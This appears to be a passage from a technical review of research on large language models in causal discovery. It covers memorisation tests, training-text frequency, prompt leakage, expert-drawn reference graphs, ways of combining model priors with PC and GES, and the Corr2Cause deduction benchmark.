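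In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish discovery from recall. Their system has GPT-5.2 draft a causal graph from descriptions of the variables, then revise it using independence tests. They asked GPT-5.2 to complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind their benchmarks and to name the paper in which each dataset had appeared with a causal graph, but it failed at both tasks.

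They then renamed the variables X1, X2 and so on, reworded the descriptions and removed the names of the datasets. On Fluxnet, which has six weather and environmental variables, the system scored 0.79, up from 0.75 before the changes. On a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, they removed the descriptions instead of rewording them, leaving only the neutral names, and the system's F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07.

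These results are good evidence that GPT-5.2 was not reproducing memorized graphs. KaPatel and colleagues conclude that it reasons from the meaning of the variables. But a reworded description of sunlight and air temperature still identifies the variables, and the model may have already learned how they are related. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model inferred the relationships or recalled them from general knowledge of the subject. F1 also fell by about 0.1 on two message-processing datasets after the rewording, perhaps because the new descriptions left out useful technical terms.

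Renaming variables can even make the task easier. Lyu and colleagues changed "HrglssDrtnAftrPrnt" to "Hourglass Duration Too Long" so that the model would be less likely to recognise the dataset. The new name hides the source, but it also describes the variable much more clearly.

### How often does the training text state the relation?

Outsiders can't check the training text of most commercial models, so Feng and colleagues used two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text is searchable. They counted how often phrases such as "smoking causes lung cancer" appeared in it, grouped the causal relations by frequency, and compared the models' accuracy across the groups.

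The models generally did better on causal relations that appeared more often in training text. For OLMo, the correlation between how often a group of relations appeared and its average F1 was about 0.8 on the task of deciding whether two variables are causally related and in which direction. OLMo's training text also contained false, reversed claims, with "smoking causes lung cancer" appearing 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Models tended to be less confident of a true relation when the reversed statement was relatively common.

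Frequency could itself be confounded, because people write more about obvious causes, and obvious causes may be easier to guess for other reasons. To address this, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between things with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on the result. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions. When they kept 1,000 correct statements and added more and more that denied the relation, the model's confidence fell.

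Blaonges don't exist, so the model could learn only what the text repeated. It would learn a false claim copied by many magazines in the same way as a true claim supported by many trials. True claims seem to be more common, at least for everyday facts. Feng and colleagues found correct statements about 12 times as often as incorrect ones, on average. That ratio is reassuring for topics such as smoking, but not for questions that most writers get wrong.

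Context matters as well as frequency. Feng and colleagues also placed relations in scenarios that made them more or less plausible. For "rain causes flooding", one scenario described light rain in a city with good drains. In one set of questions, GPT-4o affirmed 69% of the relations without a scenario, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one, so it was evidently not just repeating a fixed answer for each pair.

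Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, found apparently the opposite. They collected sentences from medical abstracts, half from a large public text collection on which six of their seven models had trained and half from after 2024. The models classified each sentence as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Their accuracy on the two halves differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. When choosing between an original sentence and its paraphrases, the models picked the original 24.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes and that more exposure would not help.

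Both findings can be right, because the tasks differ. Feng and colleagues asked models whether one thing causes another, and a model that has read the answer many times can repeat it. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues asked models what kind of claim a sentence makes. Reading the sentence during training would not teach a model the label, because the original abstract doesn't include it. Their models were also small and old. The six that had seen the text scored between 17% and 25% on a task where guessing gives 25%, so they could not show a benefit from having seen it.

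The number of repetitions also matters. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues note that models seem to need a hundred or more copies of a text to memorise it reliably, and that they did not study frequency. A sentence from one abstract may have appeared only a few times in the training data. Their result is evidence that seeing a sentence a few times has little effect, but thousands of repetitions could still have a strong effect.

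### Answers in the prompt

A model doesn't need to recall a graph if the prompt contains it. Wu and colleagues tested how much this could matter by using GPT-4 on 14 networks from the bnlearn collection. One set of prompts contained background text they had edited by hand to state causal relations directly and accurately. The other contained ordinary text from sources such as Wikipedia, with irrelevant material and possible errors. In both cases, they passed GPT-4's proposed arrows to a statistical search, which could reject any that fitted the data badly.

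With the edited text, a smaller share of the arrows GPT-4 proposed were wrong. The search rejected few of the wrong arrows in either case, so the improvement came from the editing, not the data. Wu and colleagues say this supports their suspicion about published results, particularly those on small networks whose correct arrows the researchers already know.

The experiment shows how a score could be inflated, but not how often this has happened, because Wu and colleagues did not rerun any published system with the helpful text removed. Their edited prompts were also shorter and clearer, which may have raised scores even without the answers they contained. The test of OrcheCause on the Sachs data is a definite case, since the document it used was the original paper about that network, as Yang and colleagues disclosed.

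Researchers can check how much their prompts give away. After peer reviewers raised the problem, *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate its prompts on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how easily a reader could identify the benchmark, and the other how much of the graph a reader could infer from the prompt. The ratings need to be separate because a prompt can hide that the benchmark is Asia and still reveal part of its graph by mentioning that smokers often get lung cancer. However, the ratings depend on which model does the audit, since another model may recognise more or less.

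### When the reference graph is an opinion

All these tests treat the reference graph as the truth. The Alzheimer's graph summarizes what five specialists believed, and Srivastava and colleagues report that the specialists' own graphs differed substantially. A model that scored 1.00 would have matched the panel's combined view, which perhaps no specialist held in full.

The rule for combining the experts' graphs affects a model's score. Suppose each of five experts independently has a 30% chance of including a doubtful arrow. At least two will include it about 47% of the time, but at least three will do so only about 16% of the time. Many doubtful arrows would therefore be in the reference graph under the two-expert rule used for the Alzheimer's graph but not under a majority rule, so the same answers from a model would get different scores. It would be useful to score each specialist's graph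 against a graph drawn by the other four. If the specialists typically scored 0.6, a model's 0.56 would look much better than it does next to a perfect 1.00.

Other reference graphs also rely on expert judgment. One expert drew the Fluxnet graph after looking at part of the data, and experts drew some of the computer-monitoring graphs that KaPatel and colleagues used. Language models learn from text that experts write. This gives them an advantage on such graphs over an algorithm that sees only measurements, but the advantage is real only if the experts are right.

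When Srivastava and colleagues had no original measurements, they generated artificial data from the experts' graph. The graph therefore correctly describes those data, even if the experts were wrong about the disease. An algorithm that recovers the graph from the data has correctly identified how they were generated, but a language model that recovers it from the variable names has only matched the experts' view. The model would lose points for any answer that was correct about the disease but differed from the experts' graph.

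### Is recall useful anyway?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that recall can still be useful. They point out that most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so a model that has merely memorised the literature can save the scientist time by filling in the relations between the familiar variables. They also found that combining a model's graph with the PC algorithm usually gave better results than the model alone.

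How much time this saves depends on how many of the variables are already well known. If a study has eight well-known variables and two new ones, 28 of the 45 pairs involve only well-known variables, and a model may have read the answers for those. The other 17 pairs involve at least one new variable, and they are probably why the scientist is doing the study.

A single score hides this difference. If the model gets 90% of the familiar pairs right and guesses among three possible answers for the others, it will be right about 69% of all pairs, which sounds respectable even though it knows nothing about the new variables. With separate scores for familiar and new pairs, the scientist would know which of the model's arrows to check first.

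## What happens when a model's causal guesses are combined with statistical algorithms?

A scientist studying eight familiar variables and two new ones usually has measurements of all ten, and can combine the model's guesses with that data. The crudest way is to paste the data into the prompt. When Wu and colleagues did this for 14 bnlearn networks, a GPT-4 model's F1 rose on five and fell on nine, and GPT-3.5 failed on 11. They also gave six models 100 rows of data on three variables and asked which were related. The answers got worse as the numbers included more digits beyond the first one or two, and eventually were no better than guessing.

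Most combined systems use an algorithm such as PC or GES for the statistical calculations and give it the model's guesses as edge priors, which are beliefs, formed before seeing the data, about the arrows in a causal graph. Hard priors are constraints the algorithm must satisfy, while soft priors are preferences that the data can outweigh.

### Hard priors

A hard prior keeps an arrow in the graph regardless of the statistical test results. Srivastava and colleagues built a simple method of this kind on top of the PC algorithm.

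1. Ask the model for a graph, using breadth-first questions.
2. Run PC's independence tests, but keep every link in the model's graph, even if a test finds the two variables independent.
3. Give those links the model's directions, then direct the remaining links by PC's usual rules.

A correct hard prior can fix a mistake that no amount of data would fix. In the earlier example of a faithfulness failure, X affected Z by two routes that cancelled exactly, so PC removed the link between them and wrongly made Y a collider. If the model supplies the arrow X → Z, the link stays and PC no longer makes Y a collider.

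A wrong hard prior can do as much damage. On the graph with the arrows X → Z, Y → Z and Z → W, PC recovers every link and its direction. If the model adds a false arrow from X to Y, PC misses the collider at Z, because it identifies a collider only when the two outer variables are not linked. Without that collider, it cannot direct the link between Z and W either. PC then returns one false arrow and three undirected links, and more data would not help.

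### Soft priors

A soft prior changes the score that a method like GES tries to maximise. Wu and colleagues write the new score as

σ(G; D) + σ(G; λ)

The first term measures how well the graph G fits the data D, and the second depends on the model's beliefs, λ. A common choice for the first term is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is log P(D | G) − (k/2) log N for a graph with k parameters and N cases. Adding an arrow improves the fit, but it raises the BIC only if the improvement is larger than the resulting increase in the subtracted penalty.

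Take linear relations with Gaussian noise, and let r be the partial correlation between two variables, meaning the correlation that remains after allowing for the effect's other causes. Adding a link between them changes the BIC by

−(N/2) ln(1 − r²) − ½ ln N

If r is 0.2 and there are 100 cases, the change is 2.04 − 2.30 = −0.26, so the algorithm leaves the link out. If the model puts the odds at nine to one in favor of the link, it adds a bonus of ln 9 = 2.20, which raises the total to 1.94, and the algorithm includes the link. With 1,000 cases, the data alone contribute 20.41 − 3.45, or about 17. Odds of nine to one against the link would then be too weak to keep it out, and the model would need odds of more than 20 million to one to do so.

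| Decision | Cases | From the data | Total if the model is 9 to 1 for | Total if the model is 9 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the link | 100 | −0.26 | 1.94 | −2.46 |
| Add the link | 1,000 | 16.96 | 19.16 | 14.76 |
| Choose X → Y over Y → X within an equivalence class | Any number | 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

The last row is different because graphs in the same Markov equivalence class, such as the chain and the fork, have the same BIC as each other whether there are 100 cases or a million, so only the prior separates their scores. If the program simply picks the graph with the highest score, even odds of 51 to 49 from the model would determine the result.

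The data can still override the model's guesses for some combinations of directions. With the correlations used earlier (0.8, 0.5 and 0.4), the collider X → Y ← Z scores 8.7 below the chain on 100 cases, so a nine-to-one belief in Z → Y would not be enough to make the algorithm choose the collider. But when two graphs belong to the same equivalence class, a larger sample never reduces the model's influence on the choice between them.

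The size of the bonus also assumes that the model's stated odds match how often it is right. If a model that reports odds of nine to one is right only 55% of the time, the bonus should be ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. In the example with 100 cases, the total would then be −0.06, and the algorithm would not add the link.

### Results on the newer graphs

Srivastava and colleagues tested their hard prior on their four newer graphs, using the same version of GPT-4 as before. The F1 scores below are for data with non-linear relations. PC used a standard test for linear dependence.

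| Graph | PC alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, lungs | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish buses | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications (63 variables) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On the first graph, the precision and recall imply that one of PC's seven proposed arrows was correct, compared with nine of the model's ten and 16 of the combination's 25. The combination found more correct arrows than PC and the model had found in total. PC had probably detected many real links without getting their directions right, and the model's arrows gave PC's rules for orienting links a starting point.

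The bus result is harder to explain. The model alone proposed 16 arrows, and a hard prior should have kept all 16 links, but the combined graph had only 11 arrows, seven of them correct. Perhaps the combination used a different set of the model's answers. On the 63-variable graph, no method scored above 0.07, including those that combined the model with a statistical algorithm.

The gains also depend on the statistical test and on whether the relations in the data are linear. With a test designed for non-linear dependence, the combination scored 0.73 on the Alzheimer's graph. It scored only 0.60 on the first COVID-19 graph, no better than the model alone, and 0.50 on the buses, below the 0.57 that PC reached with the linear test. On every graph, one of the two versions of the combination scored highest, but a user would not know in advance which one. When the data had linear relations, much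 of the advantage disappeared. PC with the non-linear test scored 0.72 on the buses with or without the model, and on the first COVID-19 graph the combined scores were 0.56 and 0.61, against 0.60 for the model.

All these tests also favour a combination because their data seem to come from the experts' own graphs. Srivastava and colleagues simulated the COVID-19 data from those graphs, and they report linear and non-linear versions of the other two datasets, which suggests that they simulated those too. A model that has read what experts write will therefore tend to agree with the data. Real measurements may contradict the experts or contain hidden common causes that nobody drew, and these tests cannot show how a hard prior would affect the results in those cases.

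Srivastava and colleagues also tried forbidding arrows. When they used the bus experts' list of impossible arrows, F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.70. When they forbade a random half of the links that the model had not proposed, F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on the first COVID-19 graph and from 0.62 to 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph. This makes sense, since the model had missed more than half of the true arrows on both graphs. Although a proposal from the model is some evidence for an arrow, its failure to propose one is very little evidence against it.

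In another experiment, they used the data to prune the combined graph. Removing half of the arrows lowered F1 on the first COVID-19 graph from 0.71 to 0.31. But by their description, they removed the arrows with the smallest p-values first. A small p-value means that the data support a link, so they would have been discarding the best-supported arrows. The result is therefore little evidence about whether data can correct a model's mistakes.

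### Asking only where the algorithms disagree

One way to limit a model's influence is to ask it only about the links that PC leaves undirected. The data don't determine those directions, so the model cannot override any evidence. But one wrong answer can still misdirect many links. If the true graph is a chain of 11 variables, PC directs none of the ten links, and a single answer that the first variable causes the second forces the other nine to point the same way. If the chain runs in the opposite direction, all ten are wrong.

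In *CauTion* (June 2026), Peng, Wu and colleagues ran an existing method of this kind on six bnlearn networks, and it made about as many errors as PC alone. That method keeps every mistake PC makes in adding or removing links. CauTion itself runs three algorithms: PC, GES and CaMML, a Bayesian search that gives every link a direction.

1. Accept whatever all three algorithms agree on, including the absence of a link.
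2. Quiz the model on up to 30 of the agreed pairs, marking its answers against the algorithms' shared verdict. Mark each algorithm against the majority of the others.
3. Turn those marks into a trust weight for the model.
4. On each disputed pair, add the model's weighted vote to those of the algorithms, but ask the model only if its answer could change the result.
5. If the graph contains a loop, let the model reverse or remove one of the doubtful arrows in it.

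If m is the model's accuracy and a is that of the algorithms, the trust weight is

α = (m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (a − 0.5)³]

For a model at 0.8 and algorithms at 0.9, α is about 0.30. Suppose two of the three algorithms find a link, all three are equally accurate, and the model says there is no link. Support for the link is then 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.47. This is less than half, so CauTion leaves the link out. With algorithms at 0.9, the model decides every two-to-one split over whether a link exists if it scores above about 78% on the quiz, and none if it scores lower.

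Oddly, the rule for directions can let CaMML alone decide a direction that the data cannot settle. PC and GES will normally leave such a link undirected, so CaMML provides the only vote. CauTion then consults the language model only if the model did better on the quiz than the algorithms. Otherwise, CaMML's choice stands.

Peng and colleagues tested the system using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5,000 cases per network. The table gives structural Hamming distances for CauTion, GES (the best statistical method on all six networks), and the breadth-first questions of Jiralerspong and colleagues.

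| Network | Variables | GES | Model alone | CauTion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance | 27 | 22 | 25 | 13 |
| Water | 32 | 47 | 54 | 39 |
| Alarm | 37 | 8 | 44 | 5 |
| Barley | 48 | 54 | 121 | 43 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 40 | 147 | 28 |

CauTion also had the lowest distance on every network when Peng and colleagues repeated the test with five other models, including two small ones with 8 billion parameters. When the models were instead given a plain prompt containing the correlations, they made between 13 and 562 errors on Alarm, depending on the model. The algorithms therefore protect the result from a weak model. CauTion used about 26,000 tokens on Win95pts, compared with 3 million for a method that queries the model about every pair.

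A shorter distance does not always mean better predictions about interventions. On Win95pts, CauTion's graph gave the wrong effect for about 343 pairs of variables, compared with at most 230 for the GES result. CauTion proposed fewer false arrows than GES but missed more true ones, and a missing arrow can hide many indirect effects.

The three algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the pairs in Win95pts, and they were correct on 99.6% of those. High accuracy is easy to reach on this network because only 112 of its 2,850 pairs have an arrow, so a program that never drew one would be correct on 96.1% of all pairs. On Water, the algorithms were wrong on 7.3% of the pairs they agreed on, or about 34 pairs. The final graph had 39 errors on average, so most of them were probably mistakes that all three algorithms shared and the model had no chance to correct.

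The quiz also assumes, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, that the model knows as much about the disputed pairs as about the agreed ones. Their results raise doubts about this. When the model alone settled every disputed pair, it did worse on Alarm and Win95pts than a simple majority vote of the algorithms.

Because these networks are public, Peng and colleagues created a new airport network of 15 variables, including de-icing queues, baggage handling and departure delays, and simulated data from it. CauTion made two errors, and the next best methods made five each. One of these methods, the plain prompt with correlations, had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for CauTion. Although the graph was new, it was made of familiar facts, since most people could guess that a queue for de-icing delays departures.

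### Judging the algorithms instead of the arrows

*Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system in which the language model is supposed to judge only the algorithms. The system runs six algorithms on many resampled versions of the data and records how often each one finds a given link. It averages the six figures and accepts the link if the average is high enough. If the average is close to the threshold, the model gives each algorithm a mark from 0 to 10 for that link, and the system recalculates the average using the marks as weights. It then does the same for colliders and for the remaining link directions.

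Suppose the six algorithms find a link in 90%, 80%, 70%, 30%, 20% and 10% of their runs. The plain average is 0.5. If the model gives them marks of 9, 8, 7, 2, 2 and 2, the weighted average is 0.69, and reversing the marks gives 0.31. The weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest figures, so the model cannot add a link that no algorithm found.

Li and colleagues argue that this reduces the risk of memorised answers, because the model never predicts an arrow. But the prompt includes the variables' names and descriptions, lists the algorithms that support the link, and tells the model to consider whether the link is plausible. If the model would have predicted an arrow itself, it can therefore still get that arrow accepted by giving high scores to the algorithms that found it. When Li and colleagues removed the names, descriptions and other background from the prompt, the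 advantage over equal weights disappeared. If some links remain undirected at the end, the system also prompts the model directly for their directions.

The table shows their results with GPT-5.5, as distances scaled so that 0 is a perfect graph. The BOSS method searches over possible orderings of the variables.

| Dataset | Best single algorithm | Equal weights | Weights from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
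| Alarm | 0.139 (GES) | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| Asia | 0.219 (GES) | 0.281 | 0.093 |
| Child | 0.305 (PC) | 0.260 | 0.140 |
| Insurance | 0.303 (GES) | 0.300 | 0.207 |
| Sachs | 0.309 (FCI) | 0.456 | 0.169 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.125 (BOSS) | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| Arctic sea ice | 0.438 (PC) | 0.469 | 0.427 |
| Sangiovese grapes | 0.343 (BOSS) | 0.412 | 0.373 |

The model's weights beat equal weights on every dataset. The large gains over the best single algorithm are all on the five public bnlearn networks, for which Li and colleagues simulated the data. On the last three datasets, which they call real-world, the system tied with the best algorithm once, barely beat it once and lost to it once. The system can still help an analyst avoid a bad choice, because the analyst would not have known beforehand that BOSS would do best on two of those datasets and PC on the other.

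When the same model drew the graphs itself, it got the Asia graph exactly right, which Li and colleagues treat as a sign that it may have memorised the answer. On the Child graph, its distance was 0.665, far worse than any figure in the table.

### Making the data approve each change

*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) lets the model propose changes more freely but gives it less control over which are accepted. The system starts from either an algorithm's graph or the model's own, whichever has the better BIC. The model then suggests one change at a time, adding, deleting or reversing an arrow. A program rejects any change that creates a loop or fails to improve the BIC, and the model is given a list of rejected changes before its next attempt. The search ends after five consecutive rejections for failing to improve the BIC, or after as many steps as there are variables.

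With Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, about 31% of the proposals passed. About 40% were invalid, for example because they created a loop or deleted an arrow that did not exist. On Alarm, the model alone produced a graph 61.8 errors from the reference, while AVICI, a neural network trained to predict causal graphs from data, produced one 19.4 errors away. Combining the two reduced the distance to 17.8. On Asia, the distance was 1.4 for the model alone, 3.4 for AVICI and 0.4 for the combination.

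The paper's largest reported gain in F1 is on the five-variable Cancer network, where the system raised FCI's score from 33.3% to 87.1%. But the model alone had already scored 100% on that network. The combination with FCI also did worse than Qwen3-32B alone on Asia and on Child, where its F1 was 25.2% compared with the model's 51.5%. So strictly checking the model's guesses against the data can also discard correct ones.

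CauScientist's data included samples in which the researchers had intervened on each variable in turn, which most users will not have. Such samples can reveal causal directions that ordinary records cannot. With ordinary records alone, reversing an arrow within an equivalence class leaves the BIC unchanged. The rule requires the BIC to improve, so it would reject the reversal and the arrow would keep its starting direction.

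*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, by Zihao Li and Fabrizio Russo, presented at a conference on uncertainty in AI in August 2026, describes an argumentation method that uses logic instead of scores. The language model proposes constraints on the graph based on the variables' names and descriptions, and independence tests add more. A symbolic reasoner then treats the constraints as positions in an argument, some of which conflict. For example, if one constraint from the model is that X directly causes Y, but a test finds X and Y independent, no graph that satisfies faithfulness can meet both constraints, so the reasoner has to drop one.

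This guarantees that the final graph matches the constraints the reasoner kept, so a user can trace an arrow back to them, but the constraints themselves may be false. Li and Russo call their approach conservative and report competitive results on standard networks and on random graphs with meaningful variable names, which they generated so that no model could have memorised them.

### Do unreliable priors void the guarantees?

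Wu and colleagues object to all such uses of a model's beliefs. In their view, adding a language model's answers as either a hard or a soft prior removes the guarantee that PC or GES will find the true equivalence class given enough data, because the answers are unreliable. Earlier work on background knowledge assumed that the knowledge was reliable.

Wu and colleagues are clearly right about hard priors, as the false arrow from X to Y showed. Their main objection to soft priors is that the two terms of the score are on different scales. The BIC grows with the number of cases while the model's bonus stays the same, so one term may outweigh the other. But if the bonus is the logarithm of a genuine probability, Bayes' theorem implies that the prior should matter less as data accumulate. The objection is stronger against uncalibrated bonuses, which Wu and colleagues say are the usual case.

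They also point out that some soft priors break the GES search procedure. GES is fast because a graph's score is the sum of separate scores for each variable and its direct causes, so changing one arrow affects only a small part of the total. A belief such as "smoking affects respiratory disease somehow" can't be divided among those separate scores, because it concerns every route from smoking to respiratory disease. A bonus for a single arrow avoids that problem, but it can give different scores to two graphs in the same equivalence class, and GES relies on those scores being equal.

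As the sample grows, however, the evidence for a real link and the penalty for a needless one both grow, and they eventually outweigh any fixed bonus. With enough data, a program that searches thoroughly enough will still find the right equivalence class. Even without a bonus, the original proofs don't guarantee the choice of directions within that class, or any result from a sample of 100 cases.

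The argument is similar for independence tests. Some researchers subtract a number p from the test statistic, so a link survives only if the data show a stronger dependence. Wu and colleagues correctly object that the result no longer follows the distribution on which the test relies, but the effect is easy to calculate if researchers fix p before looking at the data. For example, subtracting 2 from a statistic with one degree of freedom lowers the test's false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.6%.

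Their experiment with edited and unedited background text is the stronger evidence for their position. In that experiment, a search with soft priors rejected few of GPT-4's wrong causal arrows.

### Letting the model guide only the search

Wu and colleagues propose letting a model influence which causal graphs an algorithm considers, but not how it scores them. Their example is an evolutionary search, which keeps a collection of candidate graphs, alters and recombines them, and retains those with the best scores. The model removes unlikely pairs of variables at the start, suggests which arrows to change or how to combine two graphs, and proposes how to break loops. The algorithm makes the final choice using a standard score such as the BIC.

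The experiments used ten bnlearn networks with 1,000 cases each. Independence tests gave a better starting point than the model on small networks, but the model's starting point was significantly better on medium and large ones. When models also suggested the changes, GPT-4 did better than ordinary random changes, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did about as well as random changes.

The boundary between guiding the search and determining the result is less clear than Wu and colleagues suggest. If the model removes a pair of variables at the start and nothing restores it, the final graph cannot have an arrow between them, so the model's guess acts as a hard prior. The model's guesses can also determine the direction of an arrow. All the graphs in an equivalence class get the same BIC, so the search may return whichever one it reached first, and the model steered the search. Restoring the removed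 pairs for a final round of scoring would address the first problem, and reporting the whole class instead of a single graph would avoid the second.

### Keeping agents away from the graph

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, take the strictest position in a June 2026 paper. The group, which includes PC co-inventor Peter Spirtes, argues that agents should supply no arrows, directions, priors or constraints, because an arrow's meaning depends on how it was produced. An arrow from PC means that certain tests on certain data, under certain assumptions, gave certain results. If an agent has contributed to the graph, nobody can say as exactly what its arrows mean.

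They are also concerned about small decisions that may look routine. An agent might drop a variable, lower a threshold until a hidden cause appears, treat a hint about timing as a fixed order, or choose a direction for an ambiguous link to make the diagram easier to read. Each of these decisions changes the result, and the user may never learn of it.

They set out five criteria for a system that avoids this. Separation keeps the agent's suggestions outside the discovery algorithm. Visibility means the user can see the data preparation, the assumptions and the choice of method. Traceability connects each part of the graph to the data, settings and decisions behind it. Reversibility lets the user undo any step an agent helped with. User approval prevents background knowledge from becoming a constraint without the user noticing.

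Their platform, causal-learn+, applies these criteria on a website that requires no programming. Agents summarise the uploaded data, flag missing values, suggest ways to prepare the table, and explain which algorithms suit the data and what each assumes. They can also retrieve background literature. An existing open-source library, causal-learn, then runs the chosen algorithm without using a language model. Afterwards, the agents explain the graph's symbols and draft a report.

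Zheng and colleagues illustrate the platform with a personality questionnaire. Almost 20,000 people rated 50 statements, ten for each of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The traits are hidden variables, since the questionnaire records only answers to statements like "I am the life of the party". The analysis therefore uses an algorithm designed for hidden variables that affect one another. The resulting graph groups many of each trait's statements under shared hidden variables. It also has arrows between hidden variables and a few between individual statements.

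An agent may suggest that one cluster resembles conscientiousness, as a hypothesis for a psychologist to consider. It must not label the hidden variable as conscientiousness, add a direction, or adjust a threshold until five distinct traits appear. The graph comes from a 2024 paper, so the example shows how agents could assist such an analysis, not that they improved one. Zheng and colleagues report no test of whether the platform helps people choose better methods or draw fewer unwarranted conclusions from a graph, and they call for benchmarks to measure this.

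Opinion is unsettled even among the people who build these tools. Kun Zhang co-authored both the causal-learn+ paper and *Causal Ensemble Agent*, in which a model's marks can decide whether a link is included.

### Experts have always supplied priors

Discovery algorithms accepted outside knowledge long before language models existed. Wu and colleagues recount that Christopher Meek worked out how to use a list of required and forbidden arrows in 1995, and that Spirtes and two co-authors studied in 2020 what an algorithm can conclude when experts know the order of groups of variables but hidden causes may be present. Zheng and colleagues accept this practice, and causal-learn+ allows a constraint if the user or an expert explicitly approves it. So the dispute is about whether a model's answer can count as such knowledge without a person approving it.

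Human experts are fallible too. In 1995 many cardiologists would have approved an arrow showing that hormones protect the heart, and the five Alzheimer's specialists disagreed substantially with one another. But unlike with a model, someone can ask an expert what an arrow is based on and get an answer that helps them judge whether to believe it. An expert's approval adds little if the expert only clicks through a list that a model wrote.

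In many of these tests, combining a model's guesses with a statistical algorithm worked better than using either alone, which is a reason not to ban models' priors outright. CauTion achieved this with both weak and strong models. But most of the tests used public networks, and nearly all used data simulated from the reference graph. In such a test, a model that repeats what experts believe is usually right. None of these studies has examined the case that most worries Wu and Zheng, in which the accepted belief is wrong and the measurements could have corrected it.

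Better records would partly answer Zheng and colleagues' objection. With a soft prior, a program can report the two terms of the score separately. For the link with a partial correlation of 0.2 and 100 cases, it would print −0.26 from the data and +2.20 from the model. For a direction within an equivalence class, it would print 0 and +2.20. With a hard prior, the analyst can run the algorithm again without it and mark every arrow that changes. A reader could then see which arrows depend on the model, but not what the model's odds were based on.

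## Can a language model deduce causes from correlations stated in words?

In the systems described so far, a language model could draw on what it had read about the variables. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, took that source away. In their benchmark, Corr2Cause, the variables are called A, B, C and so on. A short text lists which of them correlate and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. A simple item reads roughly like this:

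> In a closed system of three variables, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The claim is that A directly causes C.

The answer is yes, because only the collider A → C ← B fits these facts. A claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph of the Markov equivalence class, so the answer would be no if the facts also fitted a graph without that arrow.

Jin and colleagues built the benchmark with a program that generated every distinct graph with two to six variables, worked out each graph's independences and grouped the graphs into classes. For each pair of variables, the program then tested six claims, such as "A directly causes B" or "A and B have a common effect". This produced more than 200,000 items, of which 1,162 form the test set. The correct answer is yes for about 15% of the test items.

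### An item worked by hand

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) discusses an item with four variables. All six pairs correlate, but B and D are independent given A, and so are C and D. The claim is that A and B have at least one common effect.

1. Link all four variables, then remove B–D and C–D, because A separates both pairs. This leaves A–B, A–C, B–C and A–D.
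2. Look for colliders. The only chains of two links whose ends are not linked are B–A–D and C–A–D. A did the separating in both, so neither is a collider.
3. Propagate. With no colliders to start from, no link gets a direction.
4. List the graphs that fit. If A causes D, the links among A, B and C can point in any of the six ways that avoid a loop. If D causes A, then A must cause both B and C, or it would be a collider, and only B–C is free. That makes eight graphs.
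5. Check the claim in each. C is a common effect of A and B in three of the eight graphs, and D never is.

The answer is no because the claim is true in only some of the graphs. The independences allow a common effect (a collider), but nothing guarantees one. Roy and Parbhoo also answer no, but they wrongly argue that the independences rule out a collider here.

The text gives the exact independence relations among the variables and rules out hidden variables, so the task requires only deduction, and a wrong answer comes from faulty reasoning rather than insufficient evidence.

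The labels, however, assume faithfulness, which the items don't mention. In the three-variable item, C could instead cause both A and B, with an arrow from A to B that exactly cancels the correlation this creates between them, so a very literal reader could answer no. A correct answer also depends on reading "follows" as "holds in every graph that fits". Explaining these conventions in the prompt makes the test fairer.

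### Early results

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models. BART MNLI, a much smaller model than GPT-4 trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, had the highest F1, at 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.29, and GPT-3 Curie, an older model that answered yes to everything, scored 0.26. GPT-4's accuracy was 65%, while a program that always answers no would get 85%, although its F1 would be zero.

They then fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of the task. RoBERTa-Large MNLI's score rose to 0.95, but it fell to 0.68 when they reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, and to 0.55 when they reworded the claims. GPT-2 Large's score dropped from 0.94 to 0.32 after the renaming. Since the letters make no difference to the logic, these models had evidently learned patterns in the wording of the training examples.

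### Leading a model through the PC algorithm

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, split the problem into eight fixed questions based on the PC algorithm. One is which links remain after applying the independences, another is where the colliders are, and the last is whether the claim holds in the resulting graph. Each question comes with worked examples, and the model is usually given only the answer to the previous question, not the reasoning behind it. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.64. Changing the letters in the worked examples did not reduce performance. Accuracy was close to 100% on items with up to four variables and lower with five or six.

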